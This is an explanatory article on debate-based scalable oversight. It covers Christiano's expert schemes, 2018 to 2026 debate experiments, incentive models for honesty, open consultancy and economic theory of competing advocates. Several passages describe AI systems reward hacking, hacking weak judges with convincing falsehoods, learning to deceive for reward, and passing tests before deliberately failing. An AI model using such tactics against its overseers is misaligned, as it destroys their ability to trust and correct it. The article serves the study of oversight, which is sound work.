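# Debate-style oversight with opposing AI experts and a weaker judge

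## The problem of a user who must rely on stronger experts

Debate-style oversight is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who use them. Two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who knows less than either, and the judge's verdict decides which one earns a reward. AI safety researchers consider it a method of "scalable oversight", meaning supervision that keeps working as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

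Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, illustrated the underlying problem using human experts instead of machines. In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, a copy of one of his blog posts, he imagines a group of experts and a user who barely understands their field. The experts might be finance professionals "helping" a consumer choose financial products, or physicists helping an undergraduate predict the result of a new high-energy physics experiment. They care neither about the user nor about what is true. The user has little time, and the subject is full of unfamiliar abstractions and difficult reasoning. Even so, the user wants to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they did care, which is a much higher standard than beating a guess.

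The user has one lever, control over what the experts get paid for. Christiano assumes that this control is more or less complete. His experts are indifferent, which is different from hostile: an indifferent physicist tells the truth if truth pays and invents something if invention pays better. He gives a "simple and classical example" of how a user might use the lever:

1. The user asks one expert, the recommender, for a recommendation.
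2. The user asks a second expert, the challenger, to argue against it.
3. The user, now acting as judge, rewards whichever of the two was more persuasive.

Suppose the consumer wants a pension fund. The recommender names one and praises its past returns. The challenger, who earns money only by winning, points out a yearly charge that will take most of the returns. The hope is that expecting this challenge gives the recommender a reason to name a fund without such a weakness. Christiano leaves open whether this or any other design would let the user succeed reliably.

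He used "AI control" to mean what researchers now call alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The phrase has since gained a narrower meaning, safeguards that should work even if a system is acting against its users.

### Why the user must hear the other side

A user could also ask for an explanation from a single expert, who argues for an answer with nobody opposing it. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy to measure how much the opponent adds.

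Consultancy can mislead the user when the expert doesn't care whether the advice is good. A finance professional who earns a fee whenever the consumer agrees has as much reason to argue well for a bad fund as for a good one. The professional can do this without saying anything false, by citing real past returns and leaving out a charge that the consumer won't think to ask about.

Christiano reaches the same point through a definition. One could call an action good to the extent that a person would approve of it after long, idealised reflection, but nobody can carry that out. A more usable standard is whether the person would approve after hearing a detailed explanation of the action's advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. But the AI systems that write these explanations aim to be as compelling as possible, and are honest only if it helps. For this standard to work, the explanations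 must teach the user whatever concepts the reasoning needs, and cover the alternatives and the evidence against the conclusion. Christiano notes that one author need not write all of this, and that different parts of an explanation can serve different goals. A challenger rewarded for finding faults, for example, could write the unfavourable part.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives a small example of what goes wrong when a judge stops listening early. Someone asks where to go on holiday, and the first expert answers "Alaska". The user can't tell from that answer alone whether a better destination exists. The second expert proposes Bali, which is warmer, and a judge who stopped here would choose Bali. The first expert then objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time, which would send a judge who stopped here back to Alaska. The second expert replies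 that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure at either stopping point while missing an important fact. Irving and colleagues therefore let the debate continue until one expert no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, however certain the judge feels before then.

Christiano asks whether there is an inherent gap between the conclusions a system can reach and the conclusions it can convincingly justify to someone else. If this gap exists for some questions, adding an opposing expert will not close it, because the true answer may be one that nobody can defend in terms the user understands.

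### From paying experts to training AI systems

In reinforcement learning, an AI system's outputs receive scores, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from human judgements, and RLAIF when they come from an AI judge's. The developer decides what earns a high score, much as Christiano's user decides what earns the experts their pay. His assumption of indifference also carries over, because rewarding answers that please the judge makes such answers more frequent, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the system comes to care whether they are true.

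The result can be reward hacking, in which the system learns to score well without doing the task any better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five practical research problems and traced it to a wrong objective function, meaning a score that fails to capture what the designer wanted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argued that very capable systems, if trained in ways similar to the leading models of the time, could learn to deceive in order to receive higher reward. When the judge knows less than the system, an obvious way to earn that reward is to tell the judge a convincing falsehood. Judge hacking is the form of reward hacking that exploits a judge's systematic errors, such as a tendency to favor confident prose.

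Not every task makes the judge depend on stronger experts. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can show a robotic gripper how to pick up a block, and the system can imitate the demonstration. Hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but people can recognise a good one, and RLHF relies on that ability. In harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the judge to notice even after an explanation. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), mentions an agent working in a computer-security environment and another coordinating a large set of industrial robots. For such tasks, one can train a second system to point out the flaws. Its criticisms may also be flawed, so the first system needs a chance to answer, and the result is a debate.

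Christiano saw that human experts are an imperfect stand-in for machines. People tend to follow the norms of civil discussion even when breaking them would help, and many are not very good at deceiving. A scheme that works on physicists might therefore fail on an AI system that ignores those norms or deceives well. An AI system might also reach a correct answer but be unable to explain it. Its way of thinking may be far stranger to the user than a physicist's, which is partly why Christiano doubted that the results would carry over to much stronger systems.

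He still thought people were the best available test bed, and a cheap one. The experiment in his Arbital post needs a few experts, a judge or series of judges from outside their field, a hard question, and perhaps two to eight hours. The experimenter compares the judge's answer with the experts' own answer, or with the truth if it is known. The reward can be play money, as long as the experts try in good faith to win. The same experts should face several judges in turn, so that any tricks that work have time to emerge.

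### An answer now, or a signal for training

The same exchange can serve two purposes, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the other.

Christiano's consumer wants to know now whether to buy a particular fund. The experts debate that question, and the reward exists only to make them argue hard. The verdict settles this one decision, so next year's decision needs another debate.

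A developer, unlike a user, wants the verdicts in order to train a model. Each verdict becomes a score, and over many debates the scores shape how the model answers. The debates can stop once training is over. In the design of Irving and colleagues, the two systems begin by stating their answers, and a user of the finished model needs only that first step, although the model could still simulate a debate to strengthen its answer. People do not have to judge every training debate. Developers can train a reward predictor to forecast human verdicts and check it by comparing its forecasts with people's verdicts on the same debates. OpenAI described debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals" and added that it does not guarantee good behaviour in situations unlike those in training.

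The distinction changes what counts as a good judge. If a judge gets four debates in five right, a consumer who wants an answer now will be misled one time in five, whatever causes the errors. For a developer using the judge's decisions to train a model, the cause matters a great deal. Random errors mostly add noise to the training signal, and more debates can compensate. But if the judge errs whenever an expert cites an impressive-looking statistic, training will produce a model that cites such statistics, and the judge's accuracy may fall. A judge's accuracy, measured on experts who have not trained against that judge, is therefore much more useful to the consumer than to the developer.

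### Advisor games

In *Advisor games*, Christiano wanted to define precisely what it means for people to understand a machine learning system. He proposed, roughly, that a person understands a decision if they can distinguish it from a bad one using explanations alone. A computer vision program would meet this standard if it could convince a blind person that its output was correct.

The test is a game with two advisors and a human judge. The friendly advisor wants the judge to do well on a task, and the adversarial advisor wants the judge to do badly. At the start of each round, the judge does not know which is which. Each advisor proposes a decision, and the judge questions them and accepts one proposal. A solution consists of an algorithm for the friendly advisor and a procedure for the judge, and it succeeds only if the judge does well no matter how the adversarial advisor behaves.

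In Christiano's example, a patient has certain symptoms and test results, and two machine learning systems each try to persuade the judge of a different diagnosis. They can justify their conclusions, cite the past cases they rely on, and point out flaws in each other's reasoning. They can also direct the judge to a particular piece of data or suggest a calculation to run.

An advisor game differs from the scheme with the consumer because one of the two advisors sincerely wants to help, and the remaining problem is to recognise which one. In the consumer scheme, nobody is on the user's side, so honesty depends entirely on the rewards. The advisor game is therefore a useful check on the consumer scheme. If a judge cannot identify the helpful advisor by questioning both, then rewarding experts for being persuasive will not reliably reward them for telling the truth.

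Christiano considered some shortcuts for the judge and found problems with them. One is to trust the more eloquent advisor. Unless correct answers really do have more eloquent explanations, this works only while the friendly advisor's builders are the only people who know how to build an eloquent machine. Another is to test both advisors' models on new cases with known answers and trust the one that performs better. This is reasonable if future cases resemble the test cases, but an adversarial model could do well on the test and deliberately fail later. Christiano also found a serious flaw in the game itself, because a strategy can follow its rules while defeating its purpose.

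Some decisions come too fast for a human to judge, such as how a robot should move a joint during a fraction of a second. For these he proposed a simple, fast arbiter that lets the advisors discuss their disagreement and calls in the human only when they cannot resolve it. The arbiter tracks each advisor's record between rounds and disregards those that have given bad advice.

Both posts seem to date from the mid-2010s, but this is only a guess, since neither the Arbital copy of the first nor the Alignment Forum copy of *Advisor games* carries a date. Christiano lists the first post in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, where he credits a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, Kumar (2016) describes a grant from the institute to Christiano while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Christiano remarks in the first post that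 he knows of no literature on the question.

### Debate in 2018, and what it assumes

In 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, turned the idea into a method for training AI. Two systems give their answers and then argue in short alternating statements, and a human picks the winner, with one side's gain being the other's loss. Training uses self-play, in which one model learns both roles by competing against itself. They proved that in an idealised setting such debates can settle far harder questions than the judge could check alone. They reported finding the method while studying amplification, a related scheme in which a person splits a question into parts for an AI to answer.

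Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This reference calls it the truth advantage, meaning that between equally able experts, the one who defends the true answer wins more often. In the paper's example, two experts can see a picture that the judge cannot. One truthfully says that it shows a cat and that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The other, who has claimed it shows a dog, has to explain the green and says it is a blade of grass. The first replies that there should then also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar has to invent something else. Lying is harder because each lie has to fit the surrounding facts, which the honest expert can simply look at.

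It matters that the experts are equally able, because one who is much stronger than the opponent may be able to tell lies the opponent cannot refute. This is one reason to use copies of a single model. Even between equals, the truth advantage is an assumption, and Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Testing it requires a judge who is weaker than the experts, either in what they can see or in how well they reason. Christiano had already suggested both for advisor games. The judge of a vision task could close their eyes, which creates an information gap because the experts see evidence that the judge cannot. Or a person without medical training could judge diagnoses, which creates a reasoning gap because they see the same symptoms and test results as the experts but are worse at working out what they mean. The reasoning gap is closer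 to the situation that worries people about advanced AI. In 2018, however, AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues used an information gap instead and hid an image from the judge. An information gap also requires some evidence that the experts can reveal but cannot fake. For example, if two experts argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails and nobody uncovers it, the judge learns nothing.

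## The rules of the exchange and who gets rewarded

### One round, step by step

Christiano's scheme with the consumer leaves open how long the speeches may be, who speaks last and what exactly the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had to settle all of this for an experiment at Google DeepMind. One language model learned both expert roles, and a smaller, weaker model judged. The questions were competition-style mathematics problems, and a round went like this:

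1. The recommender reads the problem, reasons in private, and writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The challenger reads the problem and the visible solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight separate times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The recommender earns the share of votes in its favour, and the challenger earns the rest.

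If six of the judge's eight votes accept the answer, the recommender's reward is 0.75 and the challenger's is 0.25. Repeating the vote makes the reward less dependent on luck. The experimenters knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, so the truth affected rewards in the debates only through the judge.

The two experts' rewards always add up to one. Irving and colleagues asked for a zero-sum game, in which the rewards add up to zero, but adding a constant doesn't change which strategy is best. Because the total is fixed, the experts cannot both get higher rewards in a round by going easy on each other.

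Kenton and colleagues also limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lowered the reward when a text went over. They did this because, in early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the judge tended to favour length, and the challenger won on almost every problem. The limit stopped this, but it also prevents a challenger from explaining a complicated flaw properly.

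The judge receives no reward. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a mathematical treatment of the game, treats the judge as a fixed setting rather than a player. It defines the "debate error" as the distance between the outcome of the debate and the true answer. In the DeepMind experiment, training changed only the experts, so they could learn what this judge accepts without the judge learning anything about them.

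### Assigned and open positions

An experimenter can tell each expert which answer to defend, or let the expert choose. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared both arrangements in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using questions with one right and one wrong answer. In their assigned debates, two copies of a model defend opposite answers. In assigned consultancy, the expert argues for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another, so the judge cannot infer the right answer from the expert's side and has to rely on the argument. The experimenters wanted to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

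When the expert chooses which answer to defend, its choice is evidence, because a capable expert will often choose correctly. In the 2024 experiments, the model chose correctly on 88% of the questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images. But a judge who expects the expert to be right may also accept its mistakes. Adding an opponent reduced this problem, but it also made the judge less accurate when the expert was right.

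For these open debates, Kenton and colleagues reused the assigned ones and selected the expert whose assigned answer matched what the same model said when asked directly. The opponent still had to defend the other answer. The procedure therefore shows how judges respond when an expert argues for the model's ordinary answer, but it can't show which answer an expert would choose solely to win.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gave both experts more freedom. The recommender writes its own solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and the challenger decides whether to agree with it. Irving and colleagues also let both experts name their own answers, which may be the same.

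The experts usually have to keep their positions, no matter who chose them. In the holiday example from 2018, an expert who has proposed Alaska and heard the case for Bali might want to switch to Hawaii. Irving and colleagues count this as a loss, because changing the answer concedes that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Without such a rule, an expert could keep changing answers until the judge liked one.

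### Turns, rebuttals and questions

In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying. In a simultaneous debate, both write at the same time and see only what was said in earlier rounds. Sequential turns let the last speaker make a claim that nobody can answer, and a dishonest challenger could save a misleading objection until then. Simultaneous turns give both experts the same opportunity, though both final speeches go unanswered. In the 2024 experiments, the choice made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues used simultaneous speeches but first showed the recommender's solution to the challenger, which needs something to criticise.

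A rebuttal gives the recommender a chance to answer the critique. Suppose the challenger says that a pension fund takes a large yearly charge, but the charge was abolished last year. Without a rebuttal, the consumer may never find out. But a rebuttal can also help a false recommendation, because it gives a recommender who is hiding a real charge another chance to explain it away. In the version that Kenton and colleagues tested in 2026, the recommender's solution and rebuttal earn the same reward, because one verdict covers both. Elasky and colleagues ran their debates with and without rebuttals, and the verdicts hardly changed.

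Judges can also ask questions, and in consultancy their questions are the only check on the expert. In the 2024 experiments, the judge could question a consultant but not debaters, because Akbir Khan and colleagues had already tried judge questions in debates and found no improvement. Elasky and colleagues left questions out after preliminary runs showed no significant effect.

### A verdict on the answer or on the better speaker

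In Christiano's scheme, the judge rewards the more persuasive expert. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Both schemes ask the judge to choose between the speakers, whereas in the two 2026 experiments the judge decides whether the recommender's answer is correct.

A verdict on the answer can differ from a verdict on the speakers. For example, a recommender might reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through a faulty proof, and a challenger might point out the fault. If the judge rules on the answer, the recommender should win and the honest challenger gets no reward. The challenger may deserve to win if the judge rules on the speakers, but a careless user could then conclude that the answer is wrong.

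A verdict on the answer is easier to use than a verdict on the experts for a consumer who has to decide about one fund. In training, however, it rewards a lucky guess as much as careful reasoning. A verdict on the experts still works when both give the same answer, since the judge can reward the one who explained it better.

### When the reward favours honesty

Whether any of these designs encourages honesty depends mainly on the probability *a* that the judge accepts a true recommendation and the probability *b* that the judge accepts a false one. The recommender receives a reward of 1 if the judge accepts and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is *a* for a true recommendation and *b* for a false one. A recommender that knows the truth gains by telling it only if *a* is greater than *b*, and the average gain over a false recommendation is *a* − *b*.

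The same condition applies when the expert is unsure. If it assigns probability *p* to a recommendation being true, its expected reward is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which equals *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*). When *a* exceeds *b*, this grows with *p*, so the expert does best by recommending whatever it rates most likely to be true.

How often the judge is right also depends on how many recommendations are true. Call that share *q*. The judge is right when accepting a true recommendation, which happens with probability *qa*, and when rejecting a false one, which happens with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*). The judge is therefore right with probability

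*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*).

The numbers in this table are invented, and *q* is 0.7 in both rows.

| | *a* | *b* | Judge is right | Reward for honesty, *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| With a challenger | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The challenger persuades the judge to reject a few true recommendations and many false ones. The judge's accuracy rises by ten percentage points, while the reward for honesty becomes five times as large.

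Accuracy and the incentive for honesty can move in opposite directions. A user who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would be right 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the consultancy judge. But then *a* and *b* would both be 1, and the expert would have no reason to be honest. Now suppose that 95% of recommendations are true and the other numbers are unchanged. The judge is right 82% of the time in consultancy but only 79.5% of the time with a challenger, because there are so few falsehoods to catch. The expert's expected reward with a challenger is still 0.50 higher for honesty than for falsehood. With these numbers, the two arrangements are equally accurate when *q* is 0.9.

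Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer more harmful in training than rejecting a right one, because the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. In the simple condition above, the two errors count equally, since each narrows the gap between *a* and *b* by the same amount. Their argument needs a further assumption, such as that the model keeps repeating whatever has once earned a reward.

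### The falsehood that works best

The calculation above overrates the scheme because it uses a single *b* for all falsehoods, and an expert who wants to mislead the judge doesn't choose a falsehood at random.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a question has one true answer, which the judge accepts with probability 0.80, and twelve false ones. The judge accepts eleven of the false answers with probability 0.25 and the twelfth with probability 0.85. The average for the false answers is 0.30, as in the table. But an expert that knows about the twelfth answer earns 0.85 by giving it and 0.80 by telling the truth, so it will give the twelfth answer every time, and the judge will be right only 15% of the time.

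Honesty earns an expert more reward only if *a* exceeds the highest *b* among the falsehoods the expert can find, and this has to hold on each question separately. An experiment that reports only average accuracy cannot show that it does. The average may be high only because the experts have not yet found a falsehood whose *b* exceeds *a*, and training rewards them for finding one.

The condition also fails when nobody can explain the true answer to the judge, because *a* is low and even a mediocre argument for a false answer may earn a higher reward.

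*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes formal debates in which honesty has the advantage. The first expert earns the probability that the judge accepts, and the second earns one minus that probability. When such a debate can settle a yes-or-no question and the true answer is yes, the first expert has a strategy that keeps the probability of acceptance above a fixed level, whatever the second expert does. The proof assumes a particular set of rules and a judge who follows them, so paying two experts to disagree is not enough to guarantee this result.

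### Why an objection alone tells the judge little

Another problem is that the challenger can earn a reward by objecting to true recommendations. In the worked example, the judge rejects 20% of true recommendations after hearing from the challenger. The challenger therefore earns 0.20 on average by objecting to one, even though its objections can only be false, misleading or irrelevant. The rewards don't discourage such objections, so the scheme relies on the judge to see through most of them.

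In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the challenger. The "Honest Broker" prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered, and the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The reward was the same under both prompts. A challenger that follows the "Honest Broker" prompt and convinces the judge that a solution is correct gets no reward, so the reward conflicts with the instruction.

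If the challenger objects to every recommendation, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects. For example, if 70 out of 100 recommendations are true and the challenger objects to all 100, the judge should still think a recommendation has a 70% chance of being true after hearing that there is an objection.

If the challenger could instead agree, the judge would learn a lot from whether it objected, before reading any of the argument. In an example that again uses invented numbers, the challenger objects to 14 of the 70 true recommendations and 24 of the 30 false ones. Of the 38 recommendations it objects to, only 14 are true, or about 37%. Of the 62 it agrees with, 56 are true, or about 90%.

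A challenger that is required to object can still help the judge if its objection is specific. If it claims that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can work through that input to check the claim. A general warning that the program "may not handle all cases" gives the judge nothing to check, and a challenger could make it about any program.

Letting the challenger agree raises the question of how to reward it. Under the rules Elasky and colleagues used, both experts can win or both can lose. They did not train models on the outcome, so their experiment couldn't show how experts would respond to these rewards. If a challenger earned a reward whenever it agreed and the judge accepted, both experts could gain by endorsing the same convincing falsehood. A challenger rewarded for defeating the other expert has a reason to expose that falsehood, but its objections are less informative.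 Elasky and colleagues found that even when the challenger could agree, debate helped only where the challenger was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

### Open consultancy as the fair comparison

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which an expert argues for a randomly assigned answer. The expert therefore defends a falsehood half the time, which a user would never ask for. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argued that the fair comparison is with an expert who chooses its own answer.

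In ordinary consultancy, as Roger describes it, the expert justifies a randomly chosen side. A non-expert judge then estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and this estimate is the expert's reward. After training, the user again has the expert justify a random side and follows the judge's verdict. In open consultancy, the expert chooses the side during training. After training, the user takes the expert's choice as the answer, without needing the judge.

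This can make a large difference. Take the consultancy figures from the table, with *a* at 0.85 and *b* at 0.75. If recommendations are drawn at random and half are true, the judge is right 55% of the time. But an expert that has learned both probabilities and seeks the highest reward will always choose the true answer, because 0.85 is more than 0.75. A judge only slightly better than chance can therefore train an expert that is always right. Roger argues that this works even for an expert inclined to mislead the user, as long as training has made it pursue the reward.

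The result reverses if falsehoods are more convincing. With *a* at 0.60 and *b* at 0.70, the judge in ordinary consultancy is right 45% of the time, while the open consultant is always wrong. If the two probabilities are equal, the judge is right 50% of the time under random assignment, and an open consultant could be wrong any share of the time. Roger replied to this last case that a user who knows the judge can't tell the difference should flip a coin instead of asking an AI.

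Roger also claimed that open consultancy can beat debate, and used small models to show how. In one, the judge's impression of each argument is very noisy. The true argument is slightly more convincing on average, but the false one may come across better in any single debate. The average impressions are *ε* for the true argument and −*ε* for the false one, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation *σ*. If *ε* is a twentieth of *σ*, a judge who compares the two picks the true one only about 53% of the time. An open consultant can't predict the noise, so it chooses the argument with the better average, which is the true one.

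In another model, the judge reads only Spanish and the experts don't know this. They support their answers with quotations from a large collection of texts, few of which are in Spanish. When the quotations are in another language, the judge has to guess, so debate reaches the right answer about half the time. An open consultant is better off telling the truth every time, in case the judge understands the quotation.

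The third model concerns answers that depend on a long calculation. An expert assigned an answer to defend has little reason to work through the calculation in front of the judge, since half the time the result will support the opponent. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose which answer to defend.

A researcher whose own experiments had used random assignment replied on the forum that nothing in Roger's argument is specific to consultancy. In debate training, too, the reward should influence which answer the model chooses, so open consultancy ought to be compared with an equally open form of debate. The researcher had used random assignment to measure how much the judge learns from each method. If an expert is already right 90% of the time, the judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything, which makes it hard to tell whether the supervision helps. Roger agreed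 that debate used as a training reward gains the benefits of open consultancy, and that ordinary consultancy is useful for finding out how well debate works.

Akbir Khan, whose reply appears in *All of Akbir Khan's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum, objected to the models themselves because they give an argument the same power to convince in every setting. In a debate, the judge has to divide belief between two answers, so the probabilities for the true and the false side add up to one, which they don't have to do in consultancy. Khan said he could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one if they saw it alone. A judge who sees both can compare them and has to choose. He therefore saw no reason to assume that *a* exceeds *b* in consultancy.

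Khan's objection is strongest where the judge lacks expertise, which is where debate is meant to help. All of Roger's models assume that the truth is at least slightly more convincing than falsehood even without an opponent. Roger acknowledged that the noisy model also assumes that putting two arguments side by side changes neither. In his reply to Khan, he agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable systems, because the interaction between arguments often matters, but he thought only experiments could show when this begins.

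Roger also suggested a combination called distilled debate. An expert predicts who would win a debate, and the user takes the predicted winner's answer without holding the debate. The prediction averages out the judge's random errors and still reflects what an opponent would say. But if the judge reliably falls for a certain falsehood, an accurate prediction will include that mistake.

Later experiments have compared debate with a stronger single expert. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main comparison because it does not force the expert to argue for something false. The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues used a recommender that was trained alone, chose its own answer, and earned the judge's votes without an opponent.

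## What economics says about competing advocates

Christiano knew of no literature on his question, but economists had been studying a closely related one since at least the 1980s. They asked how someone (the judge, in debate) should decide when the people who know the facts (the experts) each want a particular decision. Whether competition between the experts helps depends mostly on what they can say without consequences.

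### When experts can hide facts but not invent them

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition brings out all the relevant information. They assumed the information is verifiable, so an expert can withhold a fact but can't make one up.

Suppose a pension fund has high past returns and sound finances, but it also has a large yearly charge and does not let savers withdraw their money before the age of 65. Each of these four facts is in a separate document. A consumer who read all four documents would not buy the fund. The recommender, who earns money only if the consumer buys, shows only the two favorable ones. A naive consumer, who relies on those two and never wonders what is missing, buys the fund.

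If there is also a challenger who earns money only when the consumer declines, that challenger gains by producing the other two documents. Each document helps one of the experts, so together they disclose all four. The naive consumer then makes the right decision without suspecting anyone or even knowing that funds have yearly charges.

Competition between experts only works if they want opposite things. If the second expert sells a different fund with an equally large charge, neither expert has a reason to mention charges, and the consumer may never hear about them. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is generally not enough when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that it can be if the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed.

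They also found that a sophisticated, well-informed judge may not need competition at all. Suppose a consumer knows that every fund has a charge, that the seller knows what it is, and that the seller wants a sale. A seller with the lowest possible charge would show it. A seller who stays silent must therefore have a higher one, so the seller with the second-lowest charge also gains by showing it, and so on up the scale. Only the seller with the highest charge gains nothing by showing it, so the consumer can infer that a silent seller has the highest charge. But this requires the consumer to know what to ask about, and a user who relies on stronger experts often doesn't.

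### When the judge cannot verify anything

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that are free to make and that nobody can verify. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, a single expert knows the truth but wants a slightly different decision from the one that is best for the judge.

For example, suppose the right share of a consumer's savings to invest in stocks is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the adviser always wants the consumer to invest ten percentage points more than that. If the consumer believed the adviser's number, the adviser would add ten points to the right share. If the consumer subtracted ten to correct for this, the adviser would add twenty. The consumer therefore can't trust an exact number, but can trust a vaguer message. The adviser says "low" if the right share is below 30% and "high" if it is above,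 and the consumer invests 15% or 65%, the middle of each range. When the right share is exactly 30%, the adviser would like the consumer to invest 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%. Below that cutoff the adviser prefers 15%, and above it 65%, so the adviser has no reason to misreport. The consumer learns only which range the right share is in, which is much less than the adviser knows.

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied whether a judge benefits from consulting a second expert after the first. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but it is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposing biases, the judge doesn't learn everything in any equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning. A longer debate with a rebuttal can bring out the full truth. This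 result supports rebuttals more strongly than the AI experiments of Elasky and colleagues did.

The experts in this model are only moderately biased. The adviser in the example wants 40% when 30% is right and 80% when 70% is right, so the advice still depends on the truth. Krishna and Morgan warn in the 1999 version of their paper that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value."

An expert rewarded only for winning is an extremist in this sense, because it wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. Suppose the judge can check nothing. Then the recommender can say anything for a false answer that it could say for a true one, and the challenger can give the same replies. If both experts play as well as they can, the judge will accept true and false answers equally often. In the terms of the previous section, *a* equals *b*, and honesty brings no reward. Christiano's scheme therefore needs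 a judge who can check something.

Later models differ on how much opposition helps. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) recommends what it calls public advocacy, in which a decision-maker consults people with opposed interests one after another and in public. This is the only arrangement that is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal. "Efficient" means that everyone does as well as they would if all the facts were known. But in *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, the decision-maker prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite biases.

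### Why two advocates can cost less than one neutral investigator

The experts discussed so far already know the facts, but often somebody has to look for them. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explained in *Advocates* why paying two people to argue for opposite causes can be cheaper than paying one person to investigate both.

An example with invented numbers shows the reason. A town can widen a road, close it, or leave it alone. It will widen the road if it sees evidence only for widening, and close it if it sees evidence only for closing. If it sees both or neither, it will leave the road alone. Searching for each kind of evidence takes an investigator $1,200 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The town can't observe the effort, so it bases pay on its final decision.

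Suppose the town hires two advocates, one for widening and one for closing, and pays each only if their side wins. Each advocate wins by finding evidence when the other doesn't, which happens 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). On average, a $5,000 prize just covers the cost of a search, and the town pays $2,400 for both searches.

Now suppose the town hires one neutral investigator and pays them a prize whenever it changes the road. Searching on one side leads to a change 40% of the time. Searching on both sides leads to a change 48% of the time, because the two findings sometimes cancel out. The second search adds only eight percentage points to the chance of being paid, so the prize has to be $15,000 to make that search worth $1,200 of effort. On average, the town pays $7,200, three times what it pays the advocates.

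That calculation assumes the investigator decides on both searches in advance. An investigator who had already found evidence for widening would stop, however large the payment, because evidence for closing could only put it at risk. One who had found evidence for both could hide one side's evidence and collect the payment.

The neutral investigator costs more because the town pays according to its decision. If the town could instead pay $3,000 for each verified piece of evidence, one investigator would do both searches for the same $2,400 on average. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that pay for information and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

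In debate, too, the experts' rewards depend on the judge's verdict. An expert that searches for flaws in the answer it recommends and reports them lowers its own reward, so it makes sense to reward another expert for searching.

### When an expert may have nothing to show

In the pension example, the consumer could treat silence as an admission because the seller certainly knew the charge. Silence is harder to interpret if an expert might be uninformed. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares two ways of settling a dispute in that situation. In the adversarial procedure, the two parties present their cases to an arbitrator, while in the inquisitorial procedure, the arbitrator investigates alone. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. He attributed this to the burden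 of proof, which an adversarial arbitrator can place on one party.

In a simplified example, a builder and a customer disagree about whether a wall is sound, and both possibilities are equally likely. The builder has a 90% chance of having proof of the wall's true condition, and the customer has a 30% chance. Each shows proof only if it helps their own case. If neither shows anything, the arbitrator should rule against the builder, who would probably have had proof if the wall were sound. The arbitrator is then wrong only when the wall is sound and the builder has no proof, which is 5% of the time. An arbitrator who investigates alone might have a 60% chance of finding the truth, the average of the two parties' chances, and would otherwise have to guess. That arbitrator would be wrong 20% of the time.

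In this example, the advantage comes from knowing which party is more likely to have proof. If both had a 60% chance of having it, the adversarial arbitrator would also be wrong 20% of the time. In self-play, the experts are copies of the same model, so the judge may not know which expert's silence to count against it. The experts' roles can still give the judge a reason to choose one, since a recommender who wrote a solution ought to be able to justify its steps.

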